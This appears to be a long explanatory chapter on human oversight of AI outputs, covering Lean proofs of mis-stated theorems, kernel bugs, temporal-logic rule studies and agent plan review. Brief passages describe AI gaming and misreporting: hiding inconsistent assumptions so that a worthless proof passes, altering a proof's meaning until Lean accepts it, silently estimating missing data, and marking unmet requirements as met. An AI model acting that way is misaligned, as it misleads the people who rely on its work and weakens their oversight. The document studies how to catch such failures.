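Only the first question required anyone to read mathematics, and the experts could skip most of what is in Sutherland's files. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. The trusted file, which contains the hypothesis, four related theorems and everything their statements depend on, takes up 0.35 gigabytes, about 0.6% as much. Nobody read all of the trusted file for this check either, but it comes from libraries that people have used and corrected for years. One checker went through the whole proof in just over three minutes on a large computer.

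On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every check and that its theorem statements are identical to those in the original. People therefore had nothing new to judge, although nearly all of the text had changed.

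People can know that the theorem is true without understanding why. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with AI's help. The draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims, none of which it proves outright.

A non-expert can't judge the definition of the zeta function but can find out whether independent experts vetted it, whether it is older than the proof, and whether other people repeated the checks. They still have to trust experts, but those experts had to vouch for a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines.

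### True proofs of the wrong statement

Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody can prove the statement, but mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous.

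Suppose that the owner of a payment app wants a guarantee that no withdrawal can overdraw an account. An AI offers this theorem, with a proof that the kernel accepts:

`∀ balance amount : ℕ, balance - amount ≥ 0`

The owner takes the theorem to mean that the balance never falls below zero, which is true. But the balance is a natural number, which can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction stops at zero and 300 − 500 is 0. The theorem therefore holds for every payment app, including one that pays out 500 from an account with 300 in it and records a new balance of 0. The owner needed a theorem that the app pays out only if the amount is no larger than the balance.

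Division has a similar trap, because in Lean any number divided by zero is zero. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a spam filter wrongly passes at most 1% of the messages it inspects. A filter that inspects nothing has an error rate of 0/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so it satisfies the guarantee.

A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Suppose three nurses cover a week with two shifts a day, one nurse per shift, and each nurse works exactly five shifts. An AI proves that in every such roster, nobody works two shifts on the same day. But the week has 14 shifts and the nurses would have to work 15, so no such roster exists. The AI could just as easily have proved that in every such roster, somebody works two shifts on every day of the week.

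These failures are silent because the owner gets the same yes as for a useful theorem. Mathematicians know the conventions about zero and find them convenient, but contradictory assumptions can fool anyone who doesn't look for them. In a December 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute warned that an AI could make a worthless proof look believable by placing inconsistent assumptions before the theorem, though this had been rare until then.

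### An AI that solved the easier problem

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes worded them ambiguously, and, according to Quanta Magazine, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem, about writing whole numbers as sums of powers, had been open for almost 30 years. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom explained that Erdős had asked two versions of it and that the AI had solved the easier one. That version turned out to be about as hard as a competition problem, and the AI's proof apparently had no bearing on the harder version in the original paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao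 explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result.

The formal statement, which came from *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of problems written in Lean, contained another mistake. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) acknowledges that the statement included an unintended extra assumption, though Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The kernel was right to accept the proof, because it established the theorem as formally stated. But Erdős had asked a harder question elsewhere, and no proof checker could have discovered that.

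*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026, but the problem's wording on the website was so vague that nobody knew whether the proof settled the version Erdős had meant. Aristotle produced another proof two days later, after a further answer from GPT-5.2 Pro, and mathematicians now consider the problem solved.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on these problems, in which only 6.5% of 200 AI solutions graded by people were "meaningfully correct". A complete Lean proof would close only part of this gap, although *LeanMarathon* presents it as the way to close it. Lean can rule out solutions with faulty steps, but not correct solutions to a question that nobody meant to ask.

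### The checked proof and the paper beside it

A paper and its Lean code can also prove different things. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, a reader who sees a famous conjecture next to a Lean file that compiles could easily assume that the file proves the conjecture.

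A Lean proof may use a different argument from the written proof even if both prove the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI can change the meaning of a written proof until Lean accepts the result. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof that came with it.

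This is a good reason not to treat the Lean file as a check of the written argument, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem. The formal statement that OpenAI proved came from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only technical adaptations. Readers can rely on the Lean proof for whether the theorem is true, but they still have to check the paper if they want to learn from it.

*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a mismatch with a better outcome. ChatGPT had drafted a proof, and Aristotle had produced a complete Lean version of it. The mathematicians later found a gap in the draft, which confused them because Lean had accepted the formal proof. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty construction with one that worked.

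### How often formal statements are wrong

The best figures on errors in formal statements come from *Formal Conjectures*, which contained 7,559 statements at the time of the paper. People wrote the early ones by hand, while most recent contributors have used AI tools. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every statement, yet contributors have had to fix 291 errors. In at least 83% of these, the original text was accurate and clear, and the error arose in translating it into Lean.

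An audit of 100 statements from the collection found 14 that didn't match their sources, and there may be more. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so that a proof could be mistaken for a solution to the intended problem. The sample included 43 simple statements that mainly test or support definitions, so the error rate for research problems may well be higher.

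These errors occurred in an unusually careful project. When an AI writes a specification for the owner of a payment app, usually no expert will review it, and the owner may not know that subtraction can stop at zero.

Some statements are also far too long to check by eye. Xena describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and other code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated definitions carefully.

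According to Xena, the existence of a proof is the strongest evidence that this statement is right. This makes some sense, because if a faulty definition had left one group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom couldn't have proved it. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem weaker, and the error could go unnoticed.

### When the checker itself is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which is widely believed, says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof had no missing steps and Lean accepted it, but it was wrong.

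De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to a missing check in Lean's kernel. The bug let people prove `False`, a statement that can never be true and from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

People usually guard against such bugs by running a proof through a second checker. Here a recent version of nanoda, a checker written independently in another programming language, also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) complains that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher with a specialized AI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught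 all of them. So a second checker does help, although people found those mistakes by searching for them, not in a published proof.

Lean's developers have since had Claude write a new checker, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche never accepts anything inconsistent with set theory (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A second version in another language, con-ron, protects against bugs in the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but it would take very bad luck for a bug to spoil both that proof and the Riemann proof.

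Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. For now, a person who receives a machine-checked proof should worry much more about the statement than about Lean's kernel.

### Verified programs that still crashed

People also use proof assistants to show that a program meets its specification. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined how reliable such guarantees are. They reviewed and tested three systems that keep several computers in agreement, all with machine-checked proofs.

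They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, but the proofs relied on assumptions that turned out to be false. Most of the bugs arose where verified code interacted with unverified code, for example where the system exchanged data with the network. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools.

The same thing could happen to the physiotherapist's app. A proof that the database returns only a client's own notes assumes that the login page has identified the client correctly. If the page accepts any password, Ben can log in as Ana and read her notes without violating the theorem. Ordinary tests are still worthwhile for checking these assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing the edges of the verified code that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

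### Help with reading a statement

Few people can read a formal statement unaided, and researchers have found that people have similar difficulty with logical rules for robots. The obvious remedy is to have an AI translate the statement back into English so that the person can compare it with what they asked for. A good translation of the payment theorem would mention that subtraction stops at zero.

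But a model given the name `RiemannHypothesis` may repeat the familiar theorem, much as the students in the code-reading experiment predicted what a function was supposed to do instead of what it did. It would probably help to replace the names with neutral ones, remove the comments and use a model that wasn't given the original request. Definitions need translating too, or readers will miss any errors in them.

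Trying a statement on small cases is more promising for non-experts, because they can judge the results from what they know about the task. For the payment app, two cases are enough:

| Balance | Withdrawal | New balance in Lean | Does the theorem hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 100 | Yes |
| 300 | 500 | 0 | Yes |

The owner can see that the second withdrawal should not go through. Given two versions of the specification, a search like APEL's could find this row automatically. For the nurses, the tool could show one roster that meets all the assumptions, or report that it can't find any.

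Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* do something similar. The collection includes 2,144 test statements, most with proofs. A test statement might check, for instance, that a new definition gives the expected answer in an easy case. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof also regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the collection. When it succeeds, the usual reason is a mistake in the formal statement.

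Attempts to write a problem in Lean sometimes improve the original wording. Erdős problem 978 asked whether a certain kind of formula produces infinitely many numbers without large repeated factors. When people tried to write the problem in Lean, they found it needed several extra conditions, which the official wording now includes.

A *dependency graph* helps with long statements. It resembles a module map, with definitions and theorems in place of modules. A reader can start from the main theorem's statement and follow only the definitions to see what they need to read. In Axiom's case, that would be about 5,600 of the more than 250,000 lines that the file with the statement imports. The graph can't show whether those definitions are right.

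Lean's editor can also display diagrams beside a proof, such as a triangle with the points and lengths that a geometry theorem mentions. This makes it easier to notice when two points are swapped. But the kernel doesn't check the code that draws the diagram, so a diagram can be wrong even if the proof is right.

### A picture that seems to prove something false

Diagrams can also mislead when they are clearly visible. In the missing-square puzzle, four pieces form what looks like a right-angled triangle 13 squares wide and 5 high. Rearranged, the same pieces form what looks like the same triangle with a one-square hole in it, which seems to prove that area can vanish.

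Two of the pieces are triangles, one 8 wide and 3 high and the other 5 wide and 2 high. Their sloping sides look like one straight line, but their slopes are 3/8 and 2/5, or 0.375 and 0.4. In the first arrangement the long side bends slightly inwards, and in the second it bends slightly outwards:

| Shape | Area in squares |
|---|---|
| The four pieces (12 + 5 + 7 + 8) | 32 |
| A true triangle, 13 by 5 | 32.5 |
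| The second arrangement, including the hole | 33 |

The missing square's area is in the thin sliver between the two bent lines. Neither line is ever more than about 0.07 of a square's width from the straight one, which is less than a millimetre if the squares are a centimetre wide. Hardly anyone notices the flaw, even though it is visible on the page.

A proof assistant would reject any proof that the long side is straight, however straight it looks, because 2/5 would have to equal 3/8, which would mean that 16 equals 15. But somebody still has to state the claim correctly. Lean treats plain numbers as natural numbers by default, and division of natural numbers rounds down. Both `2 / 5` and `3 / 8` then come to 0, and Lean accepts a proof that they are equal.

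## Simulating a plan, and reading the rules it must obey

Anyone who only reads a plan has to imagine its consequences. A simulation of the plan is easy to watch but shows only one course of events. A rule that every plan must satisfy covers every course of events, but it helps only if people understand what it allows.

### What goes into a simulation

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to bring medicine from the pharmacy to a ward within ten minutes. An AI writes the plan, and a porter has to approve it. To play it out, the simulator needs the following:

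| Ingredient | In this example |
|---|---|
| The plan | Drive to the fire door, go through it, drive to the ward |
| A model of the world | The floor map, the robot's speed and how doors work |
| A starting state | The robot is at the pharmacy and the fire door is open |
| Assumptions about other actors | Nobody closes the door or blocks the corridor |

The porter watches an animation of the plan, in which a dot crosses the floor map, passes the fire door after two minutes and reaches the ward after six. However carefully the porter watches, the animation won't reveal that the plan has no step for a closed door. If someone closes the fire door one night, the robot will stop in front of it and wait.

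A building with ten doors, each open or closed, has 1,024 possible starting states. A computer can simulate every one, but nobody will watch that many simulations.

### One rule for every plan

The hospital's requirement can also be written as a rule that the robot must reach the ward within ten minutes. This rule has no condition about doors, so it applies whether they are open or closed.

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for rules about how quantities such as distance and speed change over time. Take the rule "always stay away from red, and eventually reach the flag", for a robot that moves on a grid for 30 steps. In STL it could look like this:

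| In STL | In English |
|---|---|
| `G[0,30] (distance to red > 1)` | At every step from 0 to 30, the robot is more than one square from red, |
| `∧` | and |
| `F[0,30] (distance to flag = 0)` | at some step from 0 to 30, it is on the flag. |

A computer can check any path against this rule and measure the margin by which the path satisfies it. For the red part, the margin is the robot's smallest distance from red, in squares, minus 1. A path whose smallest distance is three squares has a margin of 2, and one whose smallest distance is one square has a margin of 0 and breaks the rule.

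The computer can't check whether this is the right rule. In some versions of capture the flag, a player has to bring the flag home to win. The rule above lets the robot reach the flag and stay there until the game ends. A reader who pictures a sensible robot will probably imagine it coming home and approve the rule.

### Sixty-two people judge the rules

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested how well people judge such rules. They had found 25 papers that described temporal logic rules as understandable to people, but none had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

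The 62 participants included members of the public and some experts in *formal methods*, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case showed a map of a capture-the-flag game and a rule for the blue team. Blue had to avoid the red players, who never moved, and bring the flag home. Participants chose one of three answers:

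- The rule is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- The rule is invalid, because some plans that satisfy it lose.

Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer, on top of $5 for taking part. They were right 45% of the time on average, or 13.6 times out of 30. Random guessing would have averaged 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, because half of the 60 rules were valid.

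The rules appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference to how often participants answered correctly, though they preferred the English text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. People also have to work out everything a rule permits, which is difficult in any notation.

Participants approved valid rules more often than not, but they did the same with rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For an overseer, approving an invalid rule is a worse error than rejecting a valid one, because it lets dangerous rules through.

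People were also nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

The 45% figure slightly understates how well people rejected bad rules, because anyone who correctly rejected an invalid rule but chose the wrong one of the two reasons got no credit. The task was also new to everyone, and people who work with one robot for years may learn where its rules go wrong.

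### Drawing paths before deciding

The laboratory then tried making people work through examples. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) asked 55 people to judge ten rules each. In this simpler game, blue only had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of red, and people could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

A control group answered directly, while the other participants first had to draw paths on the map. They had to draw three winning paths that satisfied a rule before calling it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it before calling it invalid. For some of these participants, software checked each path against the rule and rejected any that broke it.

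| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them weren't significant. Each group had only 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded those who had given up, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, spending roughly twice as long raised accuracy by at most a few percentage points.

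The paths suggest why drawing didn't help more. People who drew paths that satisfied the rule were more likely to answer correctly when the rule was valid, but more likely to answer wrongly when it was invalid. The people who drew such paths and still approved an invalid rule understood it well enough to follow it, and approved it after drawing three winning paths. However many winning paths someone draws, there may still be a losing one they haven't drawn.

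One participant took a better approach, imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught. If even that robot couldn't lose, the rule was valid. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do this by generating paths that barely satisfy a rule and showing them to the person. They haven't tested the idea.

Experts make mistakes about temporal rules too. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies *linear temporal logic*, a related language for rules about the order of events. The work began after a roboticist introduced the language at a research talk and made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

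Greenman and colleagues surveyed 90 students, then another 57, then 29 researchers who already knew the logic, and finally had 11 students explain their reasoning aloud. The researchers made errors similar to the students'. In one question, a red light is off at first and on from then on, and respondents must decide whether this sequence satisfies the formula `Red`. It does not, because a formula with no word like "always" or "eventually" describes only the first moment. Readers can easily add the missing word without noticing.

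Greenman and colleagues' participants made the most mistakes when they translated English into formulas. An AI model can now do this translation, but its user still has to find out whether the formula is the right one. The participants also judged whether a particular sequence satisfied a formula, and they did this more accurately than Siu's participants judged whole rules. The comparison is loose because Greenman's participants had more training and only two possible answers, but it fits the idea that people judge a concrete case more easily than everything a rule allows.

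### Turning a rule back into examples

Some tools already generate the concrete cases. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which its developers used while translating dangerous traffic situations from a safety standard into STL. The user writes a formula, and the tool generates example behaviours that it can plot or animate. The user often sees that the formula differs from what they meant, and revises the formula. The developers found this useful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

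*VernaCopter* (van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets users judge a drone's planned path without having to see a formula. The user types a request, such as "Reach the goal while avoiding all obstacles", and GPT-4o translates it into a formula in signal temporal logic (STL). An optimizer computes a path that satisfies the formula, and the user watches a simulated drone fly it. If the user rejects the path, they explain what was wrong and the system tries again.

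This works well if the person is approving only that flight. A loose rule does no harm if it produced a good path and the drone follows it. Approving the rule for future flights is riskier, because it may allow a bad path next time. These papers don't include a user study of either tool, so the claim that the tools help people catch flaws is still supported only by argument.

### Showing only the moments that matter

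In many robots, a neural network called a *policy* picks the next action based on the current situation, many times a second, without a written plan. A person could watch a policy drive for hours without seeing anything difficult happen.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only the *critical states*, the situations in which the choice of action matters a great deal. Some training methods also produce an estimate Q(s, a) of how well things will turn out if the robot takes action a in situation s. A situation is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

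max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The maximum and the average are taken over all possible actions, and t is a chosen threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car on an empty road can keep straight, steer left or steer right, with values of 10, 9 and 8. The best is 10 and the average is 9, so the difference is 1. If the car in front brakes hard and only the left lane is free, the values might be −30, 9 and −30. The best is then 9 and the average is −17, so the difference is 26.

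In the main experiment, 60 people judged two policies for driving on a simulated motorway, one of which had trained for less time and failed in some simple traffic situations. A third saw ten critical states from each policy. The others saw either a minute of continuous driving or random moments. Everyone then looked at new situations and rated how likely they would be to take over from the car.

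Of the three groups, only the one that had seen the critical states was significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. This is decent evidence for choosing which moments to show people, especially since the policies crashed at similar rates, one about every 700 time steps and the other about every 640. Participants' direct ratings of trust differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

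How well this method works depends on the kind of flaw. In an earlier experiment, 72 people judged policies for the video game Pong, most of them from sets of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand. People trusted a policy much less after seeing it make a wrong move at a critical moment. But when the set left out a kind of situation that the policy should have treated as critical, their trust did not fall significantly. They were slightly more inclined to take over from the policy, but that could easily have been chance.

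People who judged data analyses with WaitGPT had the same trouble with missing steps, since nothing on the screen marked them. The problem is more serious with critical states, because they are selected using the policy's own estimates. If a car hasn't learned that a pedestrian outside a crossing matters, it will assign similar values to braking and driving on, so the situation will never be selected. It would be safer for someone other than the policy's developer to keep a list of situations that every car must be shown handling.

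*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar experiment with Pac-Man. People watched clips of three players with different amounts of training, and clips chosen by the difference in value helped them rank the players correctly. The paper notes that such studies mostly measured whether people could tell how good a player was. An overseer also needs to know where a good player will fail.

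### Plans that agents write in words

AI agents that book flights or search the web usually present their plan as a numbered list. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that shows this list before it starts, so the user can edit the steps and then press "Accept Plan". *Osprey* (2025) applies the same idea to a particle accelerator, whose operators can change or reject each step before the agent acts on the machine. *Plover* (2026) also lets people review changes that an agent proposes to its plan during the run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) identifies four kinds of oversight work among software developers, one of which is planning together with the agent.

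The best evidence so far suggests that reviewing a plan does not make it safe to watch the run less closely, contrary to what the designers of Magentic-UI expected. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the others could only read them. All of them said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

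The table covers the 127 people who could only read the plans. They belonged to two groups that differed in how much control they had while the agent carried out the plans.

| Task | Plan | Distrusted the plan (group 1, group 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Make two currency transactions | Flawed | 11%, 20% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 21%, 11% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 10%, 3% |
| Set and change an alarm | Correct | 6%, 3% |
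| Book flights | Correct | 13%, 16% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 19%, 19% |

On average, people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones, so their judgments gave no indication of which plans were flawed. This comparison is a little harsh, because two of the flawed plans still led to the right outcome fairly often. But the currency plan failed every time the agent followed it unedited, and more than four in five people still trusted it.

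The flaw in the currency plan was hard to spot from the text. The agent could carry out only one action per step, but the plan put both transactions into a single step, so the agent left one out. Participants had learned about this restriction in a tutorial, but the plan mentioned both transactions and looked complete.

He and colleagues ran all the tasks in a simulated environment and asked about trust again at the execution stage. Distrust of the currency task rose from 11% to 48% in one group and from 20% to 44% in the other. About half the participants still missed that a transaction hadn't happened. Across all tasks and participants, trust matched the facts 50% of the time for plans and 64% for their execution. He and colleagues didn't design the study to compare the two stages, and people had more information by the second question. But the difference is the most direct sign in these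 studies that people see more when a plan is played out than when they read it.

Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate of the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it also made all three correct plans worse on average, and success on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% when the agent then ran by itself. The agent used GPT-3.5, an old model. Current agents write better plans, but that doesn't make people better at spotting the bad ones, and it gives them less practice.

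People do better when they can trace a plan in their heads. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. A plan might tell the robot to leave room 1 when it was in room 3, and a careful reader could catch this by following the robot step by step. Half of GPT-4o's plans were flawed, and people judged 76% of its plans correctly. They also accepted 88% of the plans from a conventional planner, all of which were correct. If they accepted GPT-4o's correct plans at the same rate, they caught about 64% of its flawed ones.

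Chen and colleagues also let people ask GPT-4o to rewrite part of a plan before they judged it. Accuracy was then 69% and trust rose slightly, but neither change was significant. The same model had made the original mistake, so there was little reason for more trust.

Some flaws arise only once the agent starts work. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a technology company used Magentic-UI, including its editable plans. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. Someone reading a plan with the step "look up the ticket prices" couldn't tell from it that the agent would estimate one of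 them.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then compared ways of presenting finished work to twelve employees, eight of whom had also been in the first study. Participants correctly judged wrong answers 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when they saw a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions behind it. People who approved wrong answers often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. Some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks used with each design.

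A requirements list doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers included one in a fuller interface, where a green tick appeared beside each requirement marked as met in the agent's own record, even when the record was wrong. Overall accuracy was not meaningfully different, at 77% compared with 73% for the ordinary display. But people who approved a wrong answer were more confident about it with the fuller interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the ordinary display.

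### Finding the closed door

A computer can use the STL rule to search for a simulated run that breaks it. The hospital porter can then watch that run, without having to read the rule or guess which door matters.

The simplest way to search is to vary the starting state and the other actors' behaviour. The robot reaches the fire door after two minutes and needs four more to get to the ward, so the result depends on when somebody opens the door:

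| The fire door | Arrival at the ward | Minutes to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Open from the start | Minute 6 | 4 |
| Closed until minute 5 | Minute 9 | 1 |
| Closed until minute 7 | Minute 11 | −1 |
| Closed all night | Never | None |

The computer also uses the minutes to spare to guide its search. A later opening time reduces them, so it keeps trying later times until the number falls below zero. With ten doors, lifts and passing beds to vary, this is much faster than trying combinations blindly.

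The porter now sees the robot standing in front of a closed door while the clock passes ten minutes. They can judge this without technical knowledge, and they know whether staff close that door at night, which is information the computer lacks. If staff do close it, the plan needs another step, such as turning back and taking the lift. If the door is never closed, the porter can dismiss the failure as a false alarm.

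It matters that the run looks like a failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. They readily recognized the faults when a check visibly failed, but when nothing signalled a problem, they often missed the fault and remained confident. These were programming tasks, but the porter who watches the robot go through an open door is in much the same position.

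A search finds only violations of the rules it was given. If no rule forbids leaving medicine unattended, the computer will count a run as a success even if the robot parks in a public corridor for three minutes on the way. A person watching the run may object, so the tool should also show a few varied successful runs, particularly those with little time to spare.

The simulator's accuracy limits all of this. If its model treats every door as open, no search will produce a closed one. If doors open automatically in the model but not in reality, the porter will watch the robot pass through a door that would have stopped it, and nothing in the simulation will reveal the error.

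Small errors can matter as well. Suppose busy corridors make the real robot take 30% longer than the simulated one to cover any distance. When the door opens at minute 5, the last stretch takes 5.2 minutes instead of 4. The robot arrives at minute 10.2, so a run that succeeded in the simulator is late in reality. Comparing the simulator with recordings of real trips would reveal the difference in speed. Until somebody does that, the tool could treat any run with less than about two minutes to spare as a failure, since a 30% delay adds at most 1.8 minutes to the six minutes of driving.

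## Explanations in words and highlighted evidence

Simulating a plan requires a model of the world, and for many AI outputs nobody has one. An explanation is much easier to get, because an AI model will explain anything on request. Lewis asked Claude why anyone should trust the coin program, and the explanation gave a correct formula that was no use to the teacher. An explanation can also do harm if it makes a flawed output more convincing without making the flaw easier to find. This leads to *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong.

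### What an explanation has to make easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people judge an AI's answer only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to check. Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, people have to solve the maze to check the claim. If the AI draws its route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

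Two of their other examples use highlighted text. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the passage in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, which is enough to confirm the answer. Asked whether a film review is positive, an AI wrongly says yes and highlights the words that influenced it most. Those words may be genuine praise, since the reviewer loved the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader would have to read the whole review to find that out.

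Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the answer. They wanted to know when a person and an AI together did better than either alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*:

| Could people check the answer from the explanation? | Results | Person and AI together did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

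In the three exceptions, people also reached complementary performance when shown only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and knew the results. One of the five successes is the 2022 experiment with the unreliable chat assistant, and a conversation is a less obvious way to check an answer than a line through a maze.

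An explanation may also let people confirm an answer but not rule it out. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. A route to one exit hardly helps people judge which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit, though even then they would have to trust that no shorter one exists.

If an explanation is meant to help users judge an answer, it doesn't have to describe how the AI reached that answer. A valid route through a maze, for example, is just as convincing if the AI found it by luck. Much research on explanations has instead tried to describe a model's reasoning accurately. Such descriptions can help developers debug the model but often leave users unable to judge a particular answer.

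### Checking has to be worth the effort

People may not use an explanation even if it would let them check the AI's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of each option against its benefits. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, while checking it or doing the task alone takes some. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier.

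They tested this in five studies with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them, usually with 80% accuracy. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of steps such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

| Change | Size of maze | Effect on over-reliance |
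|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted route | 10 × 10 | No difference |
| Adding a highlighted route | 25 × 25 | No clear difference |
| Adding a highlighted route | 50 × 50 | Lower |
| Highlighting the route instead of writing it out | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Lower |
| Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | 50 × 50 | Lower |

The comparison with written routes is especially useful because both formats contain the same information. People who got the written route accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. To check the written route, they had to trace every step on the maze themselves.

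The effect of the bonus also makes sense. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right exit, checking is worth 0.2 cents on average at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlighting would help in the medium mazes too. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough, but almost any failed prediction could be explained in a similar way. Their last study is a better test because it measured separately how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only a suggestion and a smaller payment for solving one with the route as well. They were willing to give up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

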